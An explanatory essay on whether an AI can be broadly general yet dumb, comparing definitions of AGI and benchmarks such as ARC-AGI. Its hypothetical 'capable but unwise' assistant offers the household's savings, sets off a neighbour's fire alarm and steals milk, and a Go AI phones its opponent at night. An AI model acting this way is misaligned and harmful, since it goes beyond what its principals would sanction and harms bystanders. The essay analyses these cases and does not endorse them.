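# Whether an AI can be general and still dumb

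## Two ways an AI could be general and dumb

General intelligence is the ability to solve many different kinds of tasks without needing a separate method for each. People have a good deal of it, since the same person can learn to cook, keep accounts and mend a bicycle. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine with roughly that breadth of ability. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers felt that their field had become too focused on single tasks such as chess. Definitions of AGI differ, and many require human-level performance as well as breadth. Breadth doesn't obviously require cleverness, though people tend to treat the two as one in everyday talk. An AI might conceivably be general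 and still dumb, in at least two quite different ways.

Suppose someone tells a household assistant "get milk" and gives no further instructions. The assistant has to work out which shops sell milk, how to reach one, how to pay and how to bring the carton home.

One assistant manages this, and on equally bare instructions it also posts letters, books haircuts and waters the plants, provided that nothing goes wrong. It comes back without milk if the corner shop is shut, and it doesn't post the letter if a customs form is needed. This assistant is broad but weak, because it can do errands of every kind but only the easy ones.

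Another assistant almost never fails to get the milk. If every shop is closed at two in the morning, it finds the grocer's home number, wakes him and offers him the household's savings to open up. Or it sets off the neighbours' fire alarm and takes a carton from their fridge while they stand in the street. This assistant is capable but unwise. Its plans take skill and get the milk, but no sensible person would choose them.

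Most people would call both assistants dumb, but their faults have little in common. The broad but weak assistant can't carry out plans that a sensible person would think of at once. The capable but unwise one is very good at carrying out plans that a sensible person would reject. More skill would help the weak assistant, but it might make the unwise one worse.

### The basic terms

A task is a piece of work whose result somebody can check, at least roughly, such as getting milk into the fridge by breakfast. A goal is the state of affairs a system works towards. The goal usually comes from the task, but the two can differ. The person wants a pleasant breakfast, but the assistant may be working to get a carton into the fridge no matter what it takes.

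A method is a procedure that leads from a task to its solution, and it is "specified" when a designer or a user supplies it for that task. Every system needs some method, so the important question is where the method came from. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on the dangers of AI, illustrates this well with two drivers. Alice, new in town, memorises a route to the hardware store, another to the grocery store and a third to her office. Beth studies a map. Each route is a method. Alice may be quicker on the routes she has memorised, but Beth can work out a new one when she needs to reach a place she has never visited or avoid the rush hour.

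A narrow AI handles one or a few kinds of task, and a general AI handles many. On this account, generality, or breadth, is how wide a range of tasks an AI can handle, and it comes in degrees. The standard example of a narrow AI is Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not play checkers or drive to the store and buy milk. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, also broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. It was more general than Deep Blue, though it still could not go out and buy milk. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, though Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence*.

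A system's capability, or strength, is the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Deep Blue was very capable at chess and had no capability elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a common picture that places all minds on one line, where narrow AI counts as subhuman even where it excels and AGI is at about the human level. This picture hides the difference between strength and breadth, and leaves no natural place for a system that is broad but weak. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes a similar complaint about the idea of a mind that is simply "good" at everything.

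Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. This observation, which dates from 1988, is called Moravec's paradox. Computers did advanced arithmetic long before most robots could fold laundry or turn a doorknob. So an errand that is easy for a person may be a poor test of whether a machine is weak.

Judgement is deciding well where no clear test of success exists. An assistant sent to buy milk needs judgement when the shop has only goat's milk and it must decide whether to buy that, try elsewhere or phone home to ask. Paid work is full of such decisions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent AI models tasks from the work of her research group, Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of its index of AI capability. Poor judgement could explain this result,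 but so could a lack of skill at some part of the job, and it is often difficult to tell which from outside.

Philosophers also distinguish instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to a given goal, from rationality about ends, which would be skill at judging which goals are worth having. Someone who plans a flawless campaign to buy every carton of milk in the county has plenty of instrumental rationality, but rationality about ends would presumably lead them to drop the campaign. Not everyone agrees that the second skill exists.

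### What "without specified methods" rules out

The phrase leaves unclear who did or didn't do the specifying. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes two early statements of the idea, and they differ. Friedberg, in 1958, wanted a machine that could do things "without being told precisely how". John McCarthy, in a later writer's paraphrase, wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". These are different conditions, because a machine could easily have no instructions for a task and an enormous amount of preparation for it. The phrase can be read in at least three ways, and each gives different results for a chess program, a language model and a person.

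The designer's reading requires that nobody who built the system programmed a method for the task. Deep Blue fails because its engineers wrote the procedure for searching through possible chess moves that it followed in every game. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, does much better. It acquires its abilities by training on huge quantities of text, and no engineer wrote it a routine for putting a lease into plain English or planning a shopping trip. A person passes trivially, having no designer. Even if evolution counts as our designer, it cannot have given us a method for building skyscrapers or moon rockets, because our distant ancestors never dealt with them.

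The user's reading requires only that nobody gave the steps along with the request. Deep Blue passes because its opponent moves and the program finds a reply. A pocket calculator passes too, so this reading can't be what people mean by general intelligence, although it is probably what a customer notices first. An adult sent out for milk passes, while a six-year-old may need the steps. The reading classifies occasions more than systems, since the same language model passes when someone types "plan my shopping" and fails when someone pastes in a twelve-step procedure.

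The training reading is the strictest, requiring that the system had no training on this kind of task. A purely hand-written chess program meets this requirement because it had no training at all. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered before, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The chess program fails the developer-aware standard because the people who wrote it knew chess. A program that learned from millions of practice games fails even more clearly.

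People don't always meet the training reading of "general" either, since an adult who goes out for milk has bought milk, or something very like it, before. Humans have a reputation for generality because they also cope with new situations, such as the first week in a foreign country or the first flight to the moon. Chollet uses chess to show how easily we are misled when we judge a program's skill as we would a person's. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some broader ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a program, because it may have acquired its skill by a method that would be useless for anything else.

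Language models are the hard case, because their training covers so much that it becomes difficult to say where one kind of task ends and another begins. François Chollet also devised the ARC puzzles, a series of tests meant to pose problems that no test-taker has practised. In the two earlier versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, now thinks that training has weakened both versions. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how. A developer asks a model to generate more puzzles of the same type, has it solve them, checks the answers automatically and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can yield millions of puzzles, so a supposedly new puzzle closely resembles some in the training data. As part of its evidence, the Foundation reports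 that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is meant to restore the surprise. It consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid, and the player isn't told the rules or the goal. To keep the games distinct, the Foundation checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at most half the length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too alike. Human testers could solve every game, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

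That gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", software that keeps the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% without an adapter and 100% with one by December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard set-up with 81.2%.

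These scores are strong evidence that a language model can work out an unfamiliar task, including what the task is. They don't quite settle the question on the training reading. The models pass if the "kind of task" is one particular game, but if it is "grid games with hidden rules", the answer depends on what the developers put into the training data, which a high score alone can't show. The adapter contains no method for any game, so it hardly affects the designer's reading, but a difference of about thirty points suggests that generality is a property of the model together with the software around it.

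### Coherent, buildable, actual

"Could an AI be general and dumb?" is really three questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Asking whether an AI can be general and dumb raises three questions. The first is whether the description contradicts itself, as "married bachelor" does, which only an argument about meanings can answer. The second is whether anyone could build such a system. Physics forbids some machines that are easy to describe, such as a perpetual motion machine, and others are possible in principle but hopelessly expensive in practice. The third is whether any such system exists now. That has to be measured, and the answer needs a date because it can change quickly. Claims about what AI couldn't do that relied on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 were out of date by September.

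A single real example would answer all three questions, because it would show that such an AI exists, can be built and involves no contradiction. But such an AI could be free of contradiction and still be impossible to build, and the absence of an example today is weak evidence about what engineers could build later.

The dispute over broad but weak systems is mostly about whether one could be built. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a view that general intelligence is all or nothing, and that a system's capabilities rise sharply once it has it. If that is right, engineers should not expect to see a general system that stays weak, even though the idea makes sense. In a 2024 interview with Scientific American, the psychologist Alison Gopnik rejected the premise that general intelligence exists: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."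 On her view, different problems need different abilities, and these can work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly and are poor long-term planners, partly for the same reason. Her objection is stronger against the idea of one ability that is good for everything than against the more modest claim that some systems handle a wider range of tasks than others.

More of the dispute about the capable but unwise system is over whether the idea is coherent. If intelligence is only instrumental rationality, a system can pursue a foolish goal brilliantly without contradiction. If intelligence also includes rationality about ends, a system with foolish goals is to that extent unintelligent, however good it is at reaching them. Choosing a definition would settle this argument, but someone who lost it that way could drop the word "intelligent" and ask whether "a machine that solves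 hard problems of every kind" could have foolish goals.

### Why the answer matters

Some government policies on AI refer to AGI, and Mitchell points out that changing the definition could change how they apply. A rule covering all "general" systems might include a broad but weak assistant that endangers nobody, but requiring human-level performance at everything might exclude a system that is very capable at most things and very bad at a few.

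The question matters most for the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In one common form of that argument, a system can overcome most obstacles, including human resistance, but its goal differs somewhat from what people wanted, because the designers stated it badly or training instilled something else. The system then pursues this goal without ever concluding that it is silly or that it should stop and ask. This last step requires a system that is capable but unwise. Some critics say that a "dumb superintelligence", vastly cleverer than any human but unable to see what its makers meant, is a contradiction in terms.

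How much the critics prove depends on which of the three questions they answer. If the description is incoherent, this form of the argument fails without any experiment. But showing only that such a system wouldn't deserve to be called "intelligent" doesn't prove that nobody could build it. To rule it out, critics need the stronger claim that the ability to solve many kinds of hard problems brings good sense with it.

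## How general intelligence is defined, and what each definition allows

Whether a dumb machine could count as generally intelligent depends partly on the definition. Chollet notes that in 2007 Legg and Hutter condensed at least seventy definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Other researchers care more about how a system learns, or how it compares with a person. The choice of definition matters a good deal for the broad but weak assistant, which can run every kind of errand so long as nothing goes wrong. It matters much less for the capable but unwise one, which gets the milk by waking the grocer or setting off the neighbours' fire alarm, because nearly every definition counts it as generally intelligent.

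### Learning what nobody built in

One account, popular among people who work on AI safety, starts by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have no instinct for either, but they can learn to do both, along with many other things they didn't evolve to do. On this account, general intelligence is whatever lets a mind learn so many domains that weren't built into it. An AGI would be able to learn fields that its makers hadn't thought of when they switched it on.

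Humans are generally intelligent in a comparative sense, because they learn a far wider range of things than chimpanzees do, though not everything. General intelligence in this sense differs from IQ, which concerns differences between one person and another.

This account sets no minimum level of ability, so a broad but weak system counts as general. Humans developed breadth alongside specialised talents for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other, because we evolved step by step from earlier primates. A machine without those talents could be worse than a person at almost everything and still learn many more kinds of thing than a chimpanzee can. It might not stay weak for long, though. People who give general intelligence a central role usually think that very different tasks require much of the same underlying work, as driving a blue car and driving a red car do. If they are right,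 improvement at one kind of task should carry over to many others.

A capable but unwise system also counts as general under this account, and a standard illustration of the account comes close to describing one. AlphaGo can choose only among legal Go moves. A general AI trying to win the same game might learn that its opponent is human, that humans play badly when tired and that phone calls wake them, and then call the opponent in the middle of the night. The example shows how a general AI can plan across Go, sleep and telephones at once. Few people would admire the plan, but the account gives no reason to call the AI less general because of it.

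### A score summed over all environments

Legg and Hutter express breadth as a number. In their set-up, an agent is anything that acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but a good player eventually notices if the coins are biased and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any task fits this form.

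They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

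Under this weighting, an agent that handles everything poorly can get the same score as one that handles a single thing fairly well. Suppose that only three environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3, and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An all-rounder that scores 0.4 in each of them gets 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.35 overall. A specialist that scores 0.7 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others also gets 0.35, since 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A better specialist, scoring 0.9 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others, beats the all-rounder with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

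The specialist's high score depends on which environment it specialises in. If it had scored its 0.9 in the most complex environment, its total would have been only 0.1125. For this reason Legg and Hutter can rank Deep Blue below a very crude program that keeps a table of its observations and actions, with statistics on the reward that followed. Nine times in ten the program takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It can exploit some regularity in almost every environment, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess, and chess takes a long program to describe. Even if chess had a complexity of just 20, perfect play would add less than a millionth to the total.

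That crude program is a very clear case of "broad but weak". It can't even learn to alternate between two buttons, because its table doesn't connect one action with the one before. The measure has no pass mark, so the program counts as generally intelligent to a small degree.

A high score is evidence of breadth. In the toy case, an agent that succeeds in only one environment can score at most 0.5. In the full measure, a very high score implies good results in most simple environments and reasonable results in many complex ones. A broad but weak system would score lower, in the range where the score doesn't show whether a system is broad.

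*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out that the weighting heavily favours the simplest problems and takes the place of an actual measure of difficulty. Legg and Hutter accept that complexity and difficulty differ, because an environment can behave in intricate ways and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. If a different language swapped the complexities of the simplest and hardest toy environments, the specialist's score would drop from 0.45 to 0.1125 while the all-rounder's stayed at 0.35, so the all-rounder would rank higher. Legg and Hutter expect such changes to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they admit that they have no elegant solution. Nobody can compute K exactly, so a practical test could only estimate the score from a sample of environments.

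The measure does reward one kind of good sense, which is acting on the evidence. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, any bright player will keep saying yes, unaware that the thirteenth yes will get them shot, while a dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern may say no and live. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer because the evidence supports it, and choices supported by evidence do better on average.

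This kind of definition doesn't require sensible goals. The agent's goal is to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. If the agent earns reward whenever a carton of milk is put in the fridge, it can get full marks by taking the neighbours' milk. If waking the neighbours reduces the reward, a good agent will avoid waking them, but the judgement that this matters came from whoever designed the environment. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power and would always choose the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI would pursue a ridiculous reward as expertly as a worthwhile one. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) makes the related point that a very general formal agent need not be one that a society or an institution could tolerate.

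### Efficient learners and persistent ones

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and rejects a single scale for all possible minds. His definition adjusts for the knowledge a system starts with, the practice it has had and how much the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems have the same starting knowledge and practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. The adjustments are needed because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge.

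In his formal version, an intelligent system produces a "skill program", which contains fixed know-how for one task, and the task's scoring function evaluates the program's responses. If a company trains a neural network to play a video game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program it produces.

This makes it harder to say what "weak" means. An assistant that runs every errand badly after one morning's practice may be more intelligent than one that runs them all well after a million attempts, so low skill by itself proves little. But an assistant that has had enormous practice at errands of every kind and still manages only the easy ones must rate poorly, though not at zero, since Chollet treats general intelligence as a spectrum. His definition also allows a system to be dumb in another sense. It could be excellent at thousands of tasks,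 and sensible about all of them, and still count as rather unintelligent because it needed so much data to acquire its skill.

The capable but unwise assistant easily meets this definition, because the task's scoring function determines what counts as success. An assistant that needs only two or three tries to learn how to get milk, whatever the consequences, is a very efficient learner.

The computer scientist Pei Wang's definition depends even less on results. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* describes intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no perfect procedure for the task, and resources are insufficient when it doesn't have enough time to run one. The system must also be finite, handle tasks that arrive at any moment and have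 deadlines, and accept tasks of any content.

Wang counts a system as adapting when it changes its behaviour in response to experience, even if the world then changes too and the new behaviour turns out worse than the old. He treats fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, so by his definition a pocket calculator has no intelligence at all, however reliable its sums.

So the broad but weak assistant can satisfy Wang's definition however often it fails, as long as it learns something each time it finds a shop closed. If it keeps going to the same closed shop every Sunday, it is disqualified because it has stopped adapting, not because it is weak.

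Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that completing tasks isn't enough for intelligence. Nematode worms thrive because their needs are simple and their surroundings stable, and Crosby and Shevlin call such creatures Resilient Idiots. But they object that Wang's definition leaves out two kinds of system that do seem intelligent. A Resilient Expert has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely lacks what it needs. Bees come close when they navigate, since they can use landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and a running record of their speed and direction. A Fragile Genius does impressive things in a narrow field but copes badly outside it, like a composer of brilliant symphonies who can't reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin would therefore give more weight to success at complex tasks.

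The Resilient Expert is a good objection. An assistant that already knew what to do about every closed shop, customs form and carton of goat's milk would not seem dumb to anyone, even if it never had to adapt. Wang can reply that his conditions describe a system's overall situation, which can include many easy tasks, but this doesn't answer the case of an expert that knows enough for every task.

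If Wang accepted the amendment, the broad but weak assistant would lose some of its claim to general intelligence, because it can't do complex tasks. The unwise assistant's claim would not change. It already meets Wang's conditions, because it didn't expect the shop to be shut, had little time, and found another way. Wang does say that a system should do the best that its knowledge and resources allow, but "best" here means best for the task in hand.

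### No stupid behaviour

Stuart Armstrong's *General intelligence test* reverses the usual definition of a general intelligence as something that performs well in most environments. It defines one as something that doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment, which seems to settle whether an AI can be general and still dumb. Armstrong had been arguing about the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. A developer who knows which test is coming can build a machine to pass it, so Armstrong wants the examiner to choose a problem from anywhere, keep it secret and feel free to change the rules or cheat.

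Read strictly, this definition makes "general but dumb" a contradiction, but only because of how Armstrong uses the word "general". It doesn't rule out an assistant that turns up on the doorstep with the neighbours' milk.

The strict reading also excludes people. Armstrong grants that humans are stupid in plenty of domains and that groups of humans with computers are less so, and he concludes that generality comes in degrees. He would have to concede this anyway, because the "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method does well in every possible environment. If generality comes in degrees, a system can be general and still dumb in some domains. For example, a machine that behaves stupidly in a tenth of all domains is more general than one that behaves stupidly in half of them.

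Several readers complained in the comments that "stupidly" was undefined, and Armstrong agreed that the idea needed more work. One reader suggested that it might mean failing to achieve a substantial part of one's explicit goals. That would exclude the broad but weak assistant, which returns with nothing whenever it meets a difficulty. But it would include the capable but unwise one, which achieved its explicit goal of getting milk. To exclude that assistant, "stupid" would also have to cover bad goals and outrageous means. People disagree about whether intelligence includes judging goals and means, so the definition can't be used to decide that question.

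### As good as a human

Companies and forecasters usually define AGI by comparison with people. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists other definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. "Top-human-expert-dominating AI" must equal the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", but leave out physical skills and the specialised knowledge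 that particular jobs require.

A system that is weak by human standards fails all of these definitions, however broad it is. This may explain why the question "could an AGI be weak?" sounds absurd to someone with OpenAI's charter in mind, which makes strength part of the meaning, but reasonable to someone thinking about chimpanzees. Wang quotes an older proposal, Nils Nilsson's "employment test" of 2005, which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A broad but weak system could get partial credit on that test by doing the easy jobs.

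It isn't obvious which humans an AI should be compared with. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "human-level" doesn't name a definite standard, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up the results. In 2025 critics also complained that some definitions exclude most humans. For example, a machine that could do "anything a human can do" would have to equal the best person in every field, including Einstein in physics, and no person does that. One suggested remedy was to use grades, starting with "baby AGI", which would admit a fairly weak machine because it requires only that a system's ability to solve new problems fall within the human range, even below the average.

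Others replied that a definition that includes most people is useless. They said that most individual humans can't do the important things that humanity does, and that the old warnings about AGI were about machines that could. The critics are right that ordinary people are our best examples of general intelligence, but their opponents are right that most of the warnings weren't about machines with ordinary ability.

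Goldfeder and colleagues object to the human standard for a different reason. They don't think humans are general at all. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player ever, but programs that aren't especially hard to write can beat him easily. He seems good because other people are so bad at chess. Chollet, who does use humans as the standard, gives a similar example. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest remaining point.

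Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have answered that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This seems right, but it only shows that "general" in these definitions means roughly "as broad as a person", which is still very broad compared with anything else we know.

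How much judgement a human-level definition requires depends on what it counts. Paid work often calls for judgement. For example, few households would keep an assistant that set off fire alarms. A definition based on work therefore requires some judgement without mentioning it, but only as much as employers notice and reward. If the definition requires outperforming people only at "most" valuable work, a system could also meet it while failing at the jobs that depend on judgement.

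Hendrycks and colleagues use a list of ten abilities, from general knowledge and mathematics to memory and speed. The list covers common sense, planning and the ability to work out what other people are thinking, but not the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. The only ability with "judgment" in its name is musical judgment, which means telling simple patterns apart in music. An assistant would therefore lose no marks for setting off an alarm that it knew would infuriate the neighbours.

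Few definitions go further, although Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence mentions wisdom. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) distinguishes general systems from merely adaptive ones by their ability to form their own goals. But a machine could meet this criterion by forming a bad goal, such as collecting every carton of milk in the county.

### Performance, learning and lists of abilities

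Recent surveys sort these definitions in several ways. Goldfeder and colleagues separate AI that can *do* tasks from AI that can *learn* to do them, and then ask how wide the range of tasks must be. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts them into five families by what counts as an achievement: beating humans at tasks, replacing human workers, reaching a level on a grid such as Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, matching a human profile of abilities, and picking up new skills efficiently. A sixth position denies that a single shared definition is possible or desirable. Three groups are enough to examine whether an AI can be general and dumb: definitions by performance, by learning and by a list of abilities.

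| Definition | Group | Broad but weak? | Capable but unwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning many domains that nobody built in | Learning | Yes | Yes |
| Legg and Hutter | Mainly performance | Yes, with a low score | Yes, up to the top score |
| Chollet | Learning | To a degree | Yes |
| Wang | Learning | Yes, while it keeps adapting | Yes |
| Armstrong, *General intelligence test* | Performance | Depends on "stupidly" | Depends on "stupidly" |
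| OpenAI's charter | Performance | No | Yes, unless most work needs good judgement |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | List of abilities | No | Yes |

The groups partly overlap. Goldfeder and colleagues classify Legg and Hutter's measure as one of ability more than adaptability, and its formula does add up results. But an agent has to learn how each environment works to score well in it, and Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as "the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible". A list of abilities can also include learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists several kinds, such as forming concepts, learning from rewards and learning by watching others.

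Supporters of the learning definitions have a serious objection to defining general intelligence by performance. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues that performance tests mix up what a system knows with its capacity to acquire and use knowledge. It applies this criticism to a *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues, who argued that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence because they pass a series of increasingly demanding tests. If each test mostly measures knowledge, adding harder ones mostly gives a better measure of knowledge. But someone who wants to know whether a machine can do their accounts may not care how it learned.

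### What the definitions are for

Some of this disagreement is only about words, because people could agree about everything AI systems can and can't do and still disagree about whether they are AGI. Aguilera Briones considers the claim that AI systems have already reached AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks, and checks it against evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim holds if AGI means superior performance on a broad enough set of tasks. It fails if AGI means matching the adult's whole profile of abilities, because the systems had serious gaps, especially in long-term memory. It also fails if AGI means learning new skills efficiently, and it remains undecided if AGI means replacing workers. Test scores have changed a lot since then, but the example doesn't depend on them.

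The broad but weak assistant is a similar case. Once everyone agrees that it can run easy errands of every kind but no hard ones, we learn little more by asking whether it is "really" generally intelligent. It is more useful to ask what someone needs the definition for.

Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which guides what a researcher builds. Researchers with different working definitions could agree about every existing machine and still disagree about which one to build next. Wang's own definition has led him to build a reasoning system that shares its limited time among many tasks and may treat the same task differently the second time. Legg and Hutter's definition would lead a researcher towards better approximations of an ideal reward-collector. Chollet wants his definition to guide research and the design of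 tests, and says it isn't the "one true" definition. Wang thinks these projects are different research fields that share the name "AI" for historical reasons.

Legg and Hutter also defend using a definition of intelligence that nobody can apply exactly. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is roughly a sequence with no regularity. No finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random. But if mathematicians had defined "random" as passing a particular set of tests, someone could have constructed a regular sequence that passed them. This is a good reason for theorists to keep an ideal definition, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide by a deadline whether a rule applies.

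Forecasters need a definition that lets people estimate when general intelligence will arrive, and small changes in wording can move the estimate by decades. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. They gave the full automation of labour, which sounds almost the same, even odds only by 2116.

AI companies have their own interests in how general intelligence is defined, and *Pathways to AGI* calls their definitions political instruments. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who decides when a system has met it and who can change it. The answers don't make a definition wrong, but they matter if a contract or regulation depends on it.

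The choice of definition matters most in a rule meant to trigger safety precautions. Aguilera Briones points out that such a rule can reasonably accept some false alarms in return for acting early. A definition that excluded capable machines with bad judgement as not truly intelligent would be perverse here, because they are among the machines that most need precautions.

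## Simple procedures that work on any problem, and what they cost

A procedure can work on almost any problem while containing almost no knowledge. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe can try 0000, then 0001, and so on until the door opens. Given enough time and a way to recognise the right answer, the same approach would complete a crossword or recover a lost password. AI researchers call it generate and test. Few people would consider it clever, despite its breadth. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, pointed out in 1961 that anyone who can check a proposed answer can solve the problem by testing every possible answer, though this takes much too long to be useful.

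### The General Problem Solver

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a less wasteful program that was still meant for many kinds of problems. The user described the task, and the program used the same strategy, called means-ends analysis, for every task.

Suppose the task is to get milk. The user tells the program that the milk is at the shop and should be in the fridge, lists the available actions, and notes what each one changes. The program compares the present situation with the goal and finds a difference in the milk's location. It looks for an action that changes where things are and finds "carry". Carrying the milk home requires being at the shop and having paid, so the program turns both conditions into new goals. The first involves another difference in location, which "walk" removes. The second requires money, which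 is in a coat upstairs, so the program plans to fetch the coat before it sets out.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) needed only three kinds of goal: turning one situation into another, reducing a difference between them, and applying an action. Each kind could create goals of the other kinds, until the program reached a step it could take immediately.

Some problems can only be solved by temporarily moving away from the goal. In an old puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river one at a time, without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat with the cabbage. To do it, he has to bring the goat back at one point. A program that only reduced the difference between the current state and the goal would never make that trip, so means-ends analysis needs some trial and error as well.

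GPS proved theorems and solved puzzles, but it never managed real-world problems. Much of the difficulty was in describing the problem, which the user had to do. To describe the task of buying milk, for example, the user has to decide that the important facts are where the milk is and who has paid for it, and that decision is a large part of the work. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) discusses how to describe tasks to such a program. GPS was general in the sense that nobody programmed a method for each task, but the user had to list which actions reduce which differences, and that list is fairly close to a method.

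### Breadth against power

Newell later proposed that AI researchers see all their methods as improvements on generate and test. According to Bennett and Dietterich's *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, he mainly wanted to understand how a method's generality (the range of problems it applies to) relates to its power (how efficiently it solves them). A method that applies widely can't assume much about any one problem, so it tends to have little power.

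Bennett and Dietterich use the equation x + 3 = 10 to show why. A naive solver tries whole numbers one after another, tests each by substituting it into the equation, and stops at 7. The same solver will work on a quite different equation if someone changes the test. A cleverer solver rearranges the equation to x = 10 − 3 and produces only 7, which it doesn't need to check. Moving knowledge from the test into the part that proposes answers makes this solver much faster, but useless for the other equation.

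A general method is worse than a specialised one only when the problem has a pattern that the specialised method can use. A well-designed safe gives no clue to its combination, so trying every number is as good a method as any.

AI researchers call methods that need little knowledge of the problem "weak methods". Laird and Newell, in *A Universal Weak Method*, suggested that these may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems. This is plausible, because anyone facing an unfamiliar problem can use little else. They also described a single scheme that would behave like whichever weak method suited the knowledge available. But Laird and Newell admitted, in a passage quoted by Bennett and Dietterich, that the scheme must fail once knowledge of the task becomes complex enough, and that they didn't know where that point was.

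Newell's trade-off applies to single methods, and a system can have many. Most adults have a routine for buying milk, another for posting letters, and a habit of trying things more or less at random when the routines fail. Keeping all these takes memory, and choosing between them takes time, but having a routine for posting letters doesn't slow down the one for buying milk. So the trade-off suggests that a system will be weak if its breadth comes from only one method, but it doesn't prove that every broad system must be weak.

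### Running every program

Leonid Levin took generate and test about as far as it can go. Inspired by Andrei Kolmogorov's way of measuring the information in an object, he noticed in the early 1970s that a similar construction gave one procedure for every search problem. The procedure, now called universal search, requires only a quick way to check a solution.

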